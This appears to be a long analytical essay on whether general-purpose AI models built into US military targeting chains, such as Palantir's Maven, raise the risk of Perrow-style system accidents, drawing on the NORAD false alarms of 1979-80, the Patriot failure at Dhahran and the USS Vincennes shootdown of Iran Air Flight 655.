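# Tight coupling and interactive complexity when general-purpose AI models are wired into weapons and command systems

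## How general-purpose models entered military decision chains

Armed forces have used computers to find and follow targets since the 1950s. For most of that time each program did one job, such as tracking aircraft on radar or calculating where a shell would land. In the last few years the United States military has added large language models, the software behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. These are the best-known kind of general-purpose model, an AI model that is not trained for any single task and that users direct in plain language. In 2026 American staff used Claude to help prepare strikes in a war with Iran.

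### From sensor to weapon

A decision chain is the series of steps from sensor data through identification, assessment, recommendation and approval to the use of a weapon. Soldiers often call it a kill chain. Suppose a drone films a truck under netting beside a warehouse. There may also be a satellite photograph from the day before or an intercepted radio call. An analyst or an image-recognition program identifies the truck as a missile launcher. Staff then assess whether the launcher is still there, who lives or works near the warehouse, and whether the law of war permits an attack. They recommend an aircraft, a bomb, an aim point and a time. A commander approves or refuses the strike, usually with a lawyer's advice. If the commander approves, a crew releases the weapon.

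People at each step rely on much of the earlier work without checking it. The commander rarely watches the raw video and more often reads a summary with a name, coordinates and a recommendation. If the analyst mistook a water tanker for a launcher, the strike can destroy the wrong truck even if everyone afterwards does their work perfectly. A second look could catch the mistake, but there is little time or chance for one when a launcher can drive away in ten minutes.

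### What a language model does

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Its developer adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the model predicts well what comes next in a passage, then trains it further to follow instructions. The model answers a question one fragment at a time, and each fragment is a likely continuation of everything before it. Recent models accept images as well as text. Nobody writes rules about missile launchers into the model, so its developers have to test it to find out what it can do with a picture of one.

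Purpose-built software is written to a specification. Engineers building an aircraft tracker decide which radar signals go in, what list of tracks comes out and how much error they will accept, then test the program against those requirements. When it fails, someone can usually find the fault in the code. The tracker does only one job, whereas a language model can summarize an intercepted radio call, compare two bombs and draft a legal memo, all from one text box. No specification covers every request a staff officer might type into it, and its mistakes are written as fluently as its correct answers.

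Militaries were already using opaque software before general-purpose models, including image-recognition programs that learn from examples. In March 2026, the US defense newspaper Military Times described one such program, an experimental Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was roughly 25 percent accurate in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. The Air Force could measure that program's performance with a single number because it had only one task, but no single number can do this for a component that does dozens of tasks, some of which its users invent on the day.

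Much of the Pentagon's AI work still uses narrow, task-specific systems. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), a November article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, summarizes a review of ten military and intelligence AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. Automatic target recognition was the military's main priority. The Army plans to fit its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with AI-based sensors that detect and track drones. The review also covers language models. US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing a system of AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out several steps on its own, with a language model that combines different data sources in one interface. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller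 units that lose contact with headquarters.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

During the first weeks of the Iran war, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, explained to Euronews how autonomous weapons differ from decision support. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target with no human in the final decision, whereas with decision support a person chooses whether to act on a model's recommendation. The published accounts of language models in US strike planning describe decision support. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds the Pentagon's main targeting platform, has likewise called targeting a process and denied that AI picks the targets (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

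Sankar is selling the product, but he appears to be right that a person still formally approves the strike. How meaningful that approval is depends on what the person can check and how much time they have, and classifying the system as "decision support" determines neither.

### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon AI program. According to Military Times, it combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) in a single interface, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

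Palantir built Claude into Maven. Accounts of Claude's role there broadly agree but differ on which functions Claude itself performed. The Decoder, in *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, relayed reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates, ranked the targets by importance, recommended weapons based on stockpiles and past performance, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. US forces hit roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder attributed most of these functions to Maven as a whole, while Military Times attributed ranking targets and drafting legal justifications to Claude in particular.

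Sources told the BBC, in a story that MyJoyOnline ran as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that analysts used Maven to organize satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. The sources said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested to Euronews that the work was more mundane, such as collecting or analyzing satellite images.

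These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, and no public document separates what Claude produced from what Maven's other software produced. Anthropic, which develops Claude, may not know either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, as Clubic reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. The one-page brief still matters because it gives the commander a person's or a machine's account of the evidence in place of the evidence itself.

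Maven also has parts that are not language models, and their accuracy has been modest. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cited, Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are two years old and may overstate or understate the accuracy of the current version.

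The number of military personnel using Maven has grown quickly. According to The Decoder, more than 20,000 used it in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports later figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by the time he spoke. The deputy defense secretary had ordered in March that Maven become a program of record, a permanent program with its own budget line. The Marine Corps widened its access from October 1, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

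Most of those users probably never work on targeting. The command that moves US troops and cargo built about 33 small applications in the first two weeks of the Iran war and ran them all inside Maven, according to a single interview retold in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One summarized diplomatic cables that might affect access to bases and airspace. Another summarized the previous day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken people four to five hours. These figures come from the official who ran the work, and nobody has verified them independently.

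### The January 2026 strategy and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon backed this growth in January 2026 by adopting an AI acceleration strategy. Euronews describes the strategy's purpose as securing American military dominance by removing barriers to the use of AI and funding strategic projects. The administration calls its goal an "AI-first" military, and the strategy includes a timetable for bringing newly released models into service. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Euronews that earlier administrations had been more cautious about setting guardrails.

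Under the policy, Pentagon staff use commercial chatbots for unclassified work through a portal called GenAI.mil. It first offered Google's Gemini, then added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on August 31 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In September, an official told Vincent that the portal did not let users build agents or connect it to an inbox, and that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By November, an Army captain was describing agents that his task force builds with soldiers on platforms including GenAI.mil and Maven. One agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The restrictions that frustrated the official also kept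 systems separate, since a chatbot with no link to an inbox cannot act on it.

### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools US agencies used for classified work, according to the BBC. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it make Claude available for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to hostile states, and set six months for a handover to another provider, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

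The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, with Claude still in use. Palantir relied on Claude for its most sensitive military work, and a defense official had already conceded that disentangling it would be painful, according to Axios's *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). On March 17, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin the switch in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Washington Post reported, according to The Decoder, that the administration would have used government powers to keep the technology if Amodei had tried to withdraw it.

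The August deadline passed. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago." The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran around the end of September. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon has published nothing to settle the matter. On October 5 it told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that such models are "not just plug and play."

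A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, but on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The appeals court reasoned in part that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed that request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

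### The models in use in late 2026

Sankar said in October that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, together with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. Users who build applications choose among them. He added that the replacement had no operational impact, though Palantir has an interest in saying so. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but neither preference nor speed is a measure of accuracy.

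Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on any single model. Using several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on one of them, but it also gives staff several sets of behaviors and weaknesses to learn, and outsiders cannot tell which model is used at which step of the chain. After the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, it would not confirm who directs the Maven program, as Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

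### Other militaries

There is less information about other countries. The BBC reports that some US allies share intelligence with Washington through Maven. In Ukraine, firms build semi-autonomous drones for the front line, a narrower use of AI than Maven's. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that a human operator always commands the final strike, as did every other Ukrainian drone company the newspaper interviewed. Matviyuk gave both moral and practical reasons, saying that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

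Verdi and Khlaaf told Euronews that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military in any way. That is a sweeping claim, and a lack of public evidence would mean little for a military as closed as China's.

### The question

At several steps in the chain between sensor and weapon, American staff, at least, now work with a component that nobody can read line by line and that will attempt almost any request. It could make the chain safer. A model that compares every feed might flag that the truck under the netting was delivering water last week, a detail that a tired analyst would miss. It could also carry one wrong label into the ranking, the legal memo and the commander's brief, and the three documents would then seem to confirm one another. People who study industrial disasters call this type of harm a system accident, in which several small failures interact in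 a way that nobody foresaw and no single broken part explains the result. Militaries had disasters with older software too, so the useful question is whether an opaque, broadly capable component makes system accidents more likely than purpose-built software does.

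## System accidents: Perrow's two conditions and their critics

The American sociologist Charles Perrow arrived at the idea of the system accident through the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Of the four faults that occurred there, three had happened before and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together, they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure flow of cooling water, which made the accident worse. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow thought all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours after the accident began had not worked out what was happening.

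In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to have accidents like this one. He called them normal because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare. Engineers usually respond to danger by adding alarms and backups. Perrow argued that these additions make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident.

Most accidents are component-failure accidents, in which one part breaks, such as a dam giving way, and the damage follows in a way that people can understand, even if they cannot stop it. A system accident needs at least two failures and an interaction between them that nobody foresaw. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow described the purest case as one in which designers, managers and operators had all done nothing seriously wrong.

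### The marks of complexity and coupling

A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. Perrow calls the opposite condition linear. An assembly line is linear, since a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a breakdown near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is more complex, because a fault in the later stage can disrupt the earlier one.

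Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to notice an error and stop it. Perrow listed eight features of complexity and six of tight coupling.

| | Linear systems | Complex systems |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Parts stand apart | Parts stand close together |
| Connections | Each serves one purpose | One part serves several others |
| Subsystems | Separate | Interconnected |
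| Substitutes | Easy to find | Limited |
| Feedback loops | Few | Many |
| Controls | Single-purpose and separate | Multiple and interacting |
| Information | Direct | Indirect |
| Understanding | Extensive | Limited |
| | **Loosely coupled systems** | **Tightly coupled systems** |
| Delay | Possible | Not possible |
| Order of steps | Can change | Fixed |
| Methods | Several | One |
| Spare supplies, equipment and staff | Possible | Few |
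| Buffers and backups | Often there by luck | Only those that designers put in |
| Substitutions | Often there by luck | Limited to those that designers allowed for |

Perrow calls a part that serves several others a common-mode connection. Suppose one power supply feeds both a pump and the gauge that monitors it. If the supply fails, the pump stops and the gauge can no longer show that the pump has stopped. Information is indirect when operators must infer the state of something they cannot see, as the staff at Three Mile Island did with the reactor core.

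The two properties are separate, so Perrow crossed them in a four-cell grid. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. Engineers understand how it fails, but nothing holds back the water once the wall breaks. Assembly-line production is linear and loosely coupled. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its parts often interact in unexpected ways, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, the combination Perrow considered most vulnerable to system accidents.

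Perrow put military early warning in the same cell as nuclear plants, and "military adventures" in the same cell as universities. The difference makes sense if a campaign lasts weeks and commanders can postpone or reroute an attack. Commanders have much less freedom to do so when the decision chain runs from an image to a bomb in minutes.

Systems can also move between cells. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when controllers gained rules and narrow routes that keep aircraft apart. Perrow wrote in 2001 that nearly all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had since become more linear or more loosely coupled. He still worried because the number and scale of risky systems kept growing.

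### Who should decide

The dangerous cell also creates a problem of authority, because tight coupling calls for central control while interactive complexity calls for local discretion. When processes are fast and fixed, only people at the top can see the state of the whole system, and they need the power to order an immediate response. When small failures interact in strange ways, the operators closest to them are the most likely to understand them, and they need the freedom to depart from the plan.

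Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for an organization to have both central and decentralized control. He found that risky systems usually leaned too far toward central control, partly because designers and managers preferred it, though he granted that quick central responses had advantages. He saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign. The same dilemma arises in a decision chain, where the commander sees all the targets and the whole timetable, but the analyst may know that one particular truck looks odd.

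### The false warning of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were headed for the United States. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, told the story in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes alongside declassified documents.

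The alarm came from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, that watched for missile attacks. Its computer system had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. NORAD tested software on the same system that handled live warnings. That night a program that simulated a Soviet attack somehow fed the regular warning display, and the same picture appeared at once at the Pentagon's command center and at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard.

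The test data ran on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to judge that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Nobody has fully explained how the data got there. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version, but the National Security Archive rejects it. NORAD's commander acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and a letter from the command in March 1980 did not establish whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), attributes the alert to a coincidence between test data and a momentary circuit failure at a ground station.

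NORAD's false alerts show several of the features Perrow describes. Test and live software shared the same machines, which is a common-mode connection. Staff at the other command posts saw what NORAD's computers sent them, so their information was indirect. The coupling was tight because a false picture set off responses at several places at once. The slack came from separate sensors. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, that satellites looked for the heat of missile engines while ground radars tracked the missiles themselves, and that some of these sensors reported directly to the other command posts. A fault in NORAD's computers could not easily make both kinds of sensor report the same imaginary attack.

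Further false alarms from NORAD's computers in June 1980 show even more clearly how a safeguard can cause trouble. NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On June 3 a faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because they had no display of what their system was sending out.

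The Pentagon's duty officer then called a high-level conference to let everyone know there was no threat. Under the standing procedure, calling such a conference was also the signal for an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for takeoff. The conference was meant to end the alarm, but it led the plane to take off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

It is less clear whether the November 1979 failure was a system accident in Perrow's strict sense. Its exact path surprised everyone, but the general danger was already known. NORAD officials had asked for a separate computer for testing and had not received the money. GAO classed the failure as preventable. The Air Force later built a separate test center for $16 million.

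### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave Perrow's theory its best-known military test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear force and asked whether Perrow or the high-reliability researchers, who emphasize training, learning from experience and shared safety goals, explained them better. The nuclear force was a hard case for Perrow because its members were disciplined and everyone understood how much harm a mistake might do. If good organization could prevent dangerous accidents anywhere, it should have prevented them in the nuclear force.

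According to Perrow, Sagan found the high-reliability account inadequate. Sagan also added two reasons why accidents persist: people in these organizations have limited information and attention, so they handle problems more haphazardly than the plans assume, and the many organizations within the nuclear force had interests of their own. Training was ineffective, units often failed to learn from accidents, and the lessons they did draw could be counterproductive.

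The false warnings fit this account fairly well. On March 5 and 6, 1980, four months after Brzezinski's phone calls, test data was twice more mistaken for real data. In one case, software matched a simulated target to a real one. In the other, an operator in Australia followed mistaken instructions and set a switch to the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows that staff caught both errors immediately and that no forces reacted. Everyone involved in the second test had 72 hours' notice and was connected by a voice line during it. NORAD had learned to watch its tests closely but not to keep test data out of the warning system.

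Officials and Sagan interpreted the same events in opposite ways. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked in June 1980, because people recognized that the data was false and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Sagan pointed out that a false warning during a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis might have ended worse. His cases are good evidence that failures kept recurring despite strong reasons to prevent them, but weaker evidence about how likely an accidental nuclear war was, since none occurred and nobody can say how often the remaining checks would have held.

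### Problems of measurement and proof

The most basic complaint about Perrow's theory is that nobody can measure its two main properties, complexity and coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 to "ill-defined concepts" and to the lack of criteria for measuring them. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, took up the objection and reviewed earlier attempts to answer it. One was Wolf's index for oil refineries, which used their processing units, pipes and control points to estimate how many different states a refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. This supports Perrow, but the index works only for refineries.

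Sammarco tried to measure software complexity by drawing a program's requirements as a network, with an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. One of his 15 measures counts the independent paths through the network. For a simple connected network, this is the number of arrows minus the number of variables, plus two. Four variables joined in a line by three arrows have one path, and the same four joined by seven arrows have five. Sammarco had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the 15 measures were correlated with their ratings.

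Sammarco studied a lighting system, which is very different from a weapon, and measured complexity but not coupling. Anyone who calls a military decision chain complex or tightly coupled still has to argue the case one characteristic at a time.

Critics also doubt that any evidence could count against the theory. If a plant runs safely for forty years, a defender can reply that its accident has not happened yet. If an accident turns out to have an ordinary cause, the defender can classify it as a component-failure accident rather than a system accident, as Perrow himself did with Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) cite a related objection by Shrivastava and colleagues that an accident certain to happen eventually may not matter in practice if the system will go out of service long before then.

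The theory is easier to defend as a claim that complex, tightly coupled systems should have system accidents at a higher rate than other systems. Wolf's refinery study could have contradicted that claim but did not. Judgments about how tightly a system is coupled can still be wrong. Many people expected computer failures to spread around the world at the start of 2000. Many failures occurred, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow wrote that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. A claim about rates does not imply that an accident is inevitable within any useful period, but someone choosing between two designs for a decision chain needs only to compare their risks.

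### Accidents with known causes

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software contained a timing error that made its tracking less precise the longer it ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not treat the upgrade as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to keep the computer running for so long.

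Ding uses the Patriot case to argue that Perrow's theory misses an important kind of military accident. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but people understood the fault and had a remedy for it. Ding attributes the accident to the way the military buys software, which kept the programmers from learning how soldiers used the system.

Perrow answered some arguments of this sort by pointing out that investigators look for conditions that explain an accident and nearly always find some, but rarely check how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident. A cause that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of hundreds of similar faults. He gave the example of a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, which federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic leak and described afterwards as an accident waiting to happen.

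That answer does not work for Dhahran, because the patch existed before the missile struck. Perrow would have to class the failure as a component-failure accident, which his definitions allow, but his theory then explains a smaller share of the deaths that software causes. Coupling still helps explain why this fault was so deadly, since nobody can restart a computer while a missile is on its way. Dhahran is a good reason to look for neglected warnings before blaming a system's structure.

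### Safety as control of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies software safety, accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis but rejects his pessimism. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that an accident can happen when every part works as intended, if the parts interact in an unsafe way. Making the parts more reliable does not prevent such accidents. Three Mile Island partly fits this description, since its gauges gave correct readings and its operators followed their training. Safety therefore depends on controlling how the parts of a system affect one another, including the people and the organization around the machines.

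Leveson and her colleagues also argue that Perrow reached his gloomy conclusion because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or adding backups. They agree with him that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts, and they can do so without predicting every accident, just as a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink it.

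This is a fair objection to the argument that safeguards always add complexity, but Perrow's 2001 article is closer to Leveson's position than that argument is. He recommended loosening the coupling between parts of dangerous systems and moving the systems away from people. He noted that Canada's CANDU reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. Leveson and her colleagues likewise say that designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems because they often do more, and do it more efficiently. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether organizations will give up some of that performance.

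NORAD did so after its false alarms. It moved software testing to a separate site, changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and added a display of everything NORAD sent to the other command posts. The first two changes separated things that had been connected, and the display let operators see what had been hidden. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, failures in the warning system continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures. The record cannot prove that the redesign was responsible, but this is the result one would expect from Leveson's approach.

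War limits how far designers can take this approach, because an enemy sets part of the timetable. NORAD staff could not slow a missile down, but they could compare two kinds of sensor in the minutes they had. A system can therefore have some slack even when the time available is fixed.

### Four tests for an accident

An investigator can turn Perrow's marks and his critics' objections into four tests. The first two concern complexity and the others concern coupling.

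- **Had anyone foreseen the interaction?** The evidence should date from before the accident, like the Patriot patch or NORAD's request for a separate test computer. An explanation that investigators put together afterwards does not count.
- **Could the operators see it while it was happening?** It is not enough that the information existed somewhere. At NORAD in June 1980 the people who could have recognized the error had no view of the outgoing messages.
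- **Was there time to stop it?** This means comparing the time between the first error and the irreversible step with the time a real check takes. Eight minutes was enough in 1979 because other sensors could answer quickly.
- **Were there alternatives?** These might include an independent source of information, another way to do the job, or permission to wait.

If the answer to all four questions is no, the case is close to Perrow's system accident. If someone had foreseen the problem and done nothing, the better explanation is probably a failure of management, as at Dhahran. Many cases will fall in between, like the November 1979 warning. Investigators should also apply the same tests to decision chains that had the same features but caused no harm, since a feature common to both groups cannot explain the accident by itself.

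## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a powerful radar to computers that could track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. Aegis was purpose-built software, and it tracked the airliner correctly from the runway until the missiles hit.

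Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments from the senior officers who reviewed them. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the course, speed and altitude of the aircraft Aegis tracked and many of the operators' button presses. The crew's memories often differed from the tapes.

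### The fight with the gunboats

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1988, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. The US Navy had been escorting tankers there since the year before. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, and afterwards American commanders told ship captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield on the Strait of Hormuz that airliners also used. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

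Vincennes had arrived in May on short notice. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account from the Navy's history office, no Aegis cruiser had operated in the Gulf's confined waters before, and the Navy's top admiral had objected to sending one.

On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats were threatening merchant ships in the strait. A helicopter from Vincennes went to watch them, and one boat fired about ten rounds ahead of it. Captain William Rogers, who commanded the cruiser, headed for the boats at full speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. Both ships crossed into Iranian waters, which Cox describes as a violation of standing orders. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander, gave permission to open fire without knowing they had crossed. Fogarty nevertheless found that Rogers had correctly applied the rules of engagement, which let a ship pursue an attacker into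 the attacker's own waters if the attacker still posed an imminent threat. The shooting began at 06:43 Greenwich time.

### From take-off to the firing key

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The pilot climbed toward 14,000 feet along a published air route 20 nautical miles wide and stayed three to four miles from its center line. Vincennes's radar picked up the aircraft over the runway, 47 miles away. Under a standing order, the crew labeled every aircraft that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy."

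The crew used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a coded reply. Mode II is for military aircraft, while both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III. Aegis automatically queried Flight 655 and received only a Mode III reply, code 6760, which the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned.

The crew could also send queries by hand from a separate unit, which accepted replies only from within a chosen band of distances, called the range gate. The identification supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the range gate stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. He then saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the reply had probably come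 from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. That day's weather had created a duct, a layer of air that carries radio signals much farther than usual.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit. Several people believed they had also heard "F-14" from the ship's signals intelligence room, although the operator there denied reporting it. Another sailor tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens in front of Rogers. Within about a minute the label had gone out by radio to Less's headquarters. The apparent agreement among several sources came largely from one misplaced reply and possibly a misheard voice.

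Two people on Vincennes considered another explanation. The identification supervisor checked the list of commercial flights and found no match, which Cox attributes to the dark control room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late take-off. An officer who saw the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

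The ship began radio warnings at 06:49. Fogarty counted five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, while Cox counts seven and three. The aircraft did not reply, but Rogers could infer little from that. The Navy's briefing for ships entering the Gulf had advised that commercial pilots would not answer on the military frequency, where some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14." The civilian warnings gave a course and speed, but Fogarty judged that they did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. The pilot was also busy with his climb and with air traffic control. Vincennes could not easily have reached him on the air traffic control frequency, because its only radio for civilian frequencies stayed on the distress channel and retuning it could take an hour.

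At 06:51 Vincennes told Less's staff that it would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The staff agreed but told the ship to warn it first. They had no usable live data of their own to check the identification against. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire, partly because the ship had detected none of the radar signals an F-14 might give off. Instead, he had the ship's missile-guidance radar pointed at the aircraft. A fighter's warning receiver would alert its pilot to this, but airliners do not normally carry one.

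Meanwhile, one of the ship's two large guns had jammed. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun at the gunboats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room.

At about 06:53:45, with the aircraft roughly 15 miles away, Rogers began to hear reports that it was descending, although it climbed until it was hit. The reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed aircraft data to the senior officers. Rogers's air-defense adviser repeated them to him. Rogers believed that his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit Flight 655 at 13,500 feet, eight miles away.

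### The reports of descent

Fogarty found that many of the altitudes the crew recalled did not match the tapes.

| Distance from ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The figures in the last column come from three people, so they do not form a single record of an aircraft descending. Memory probably distorted some of them. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the wreck's altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit. But Rogers heard the warnings of descent before he fired, so later confusion cannot explain them.

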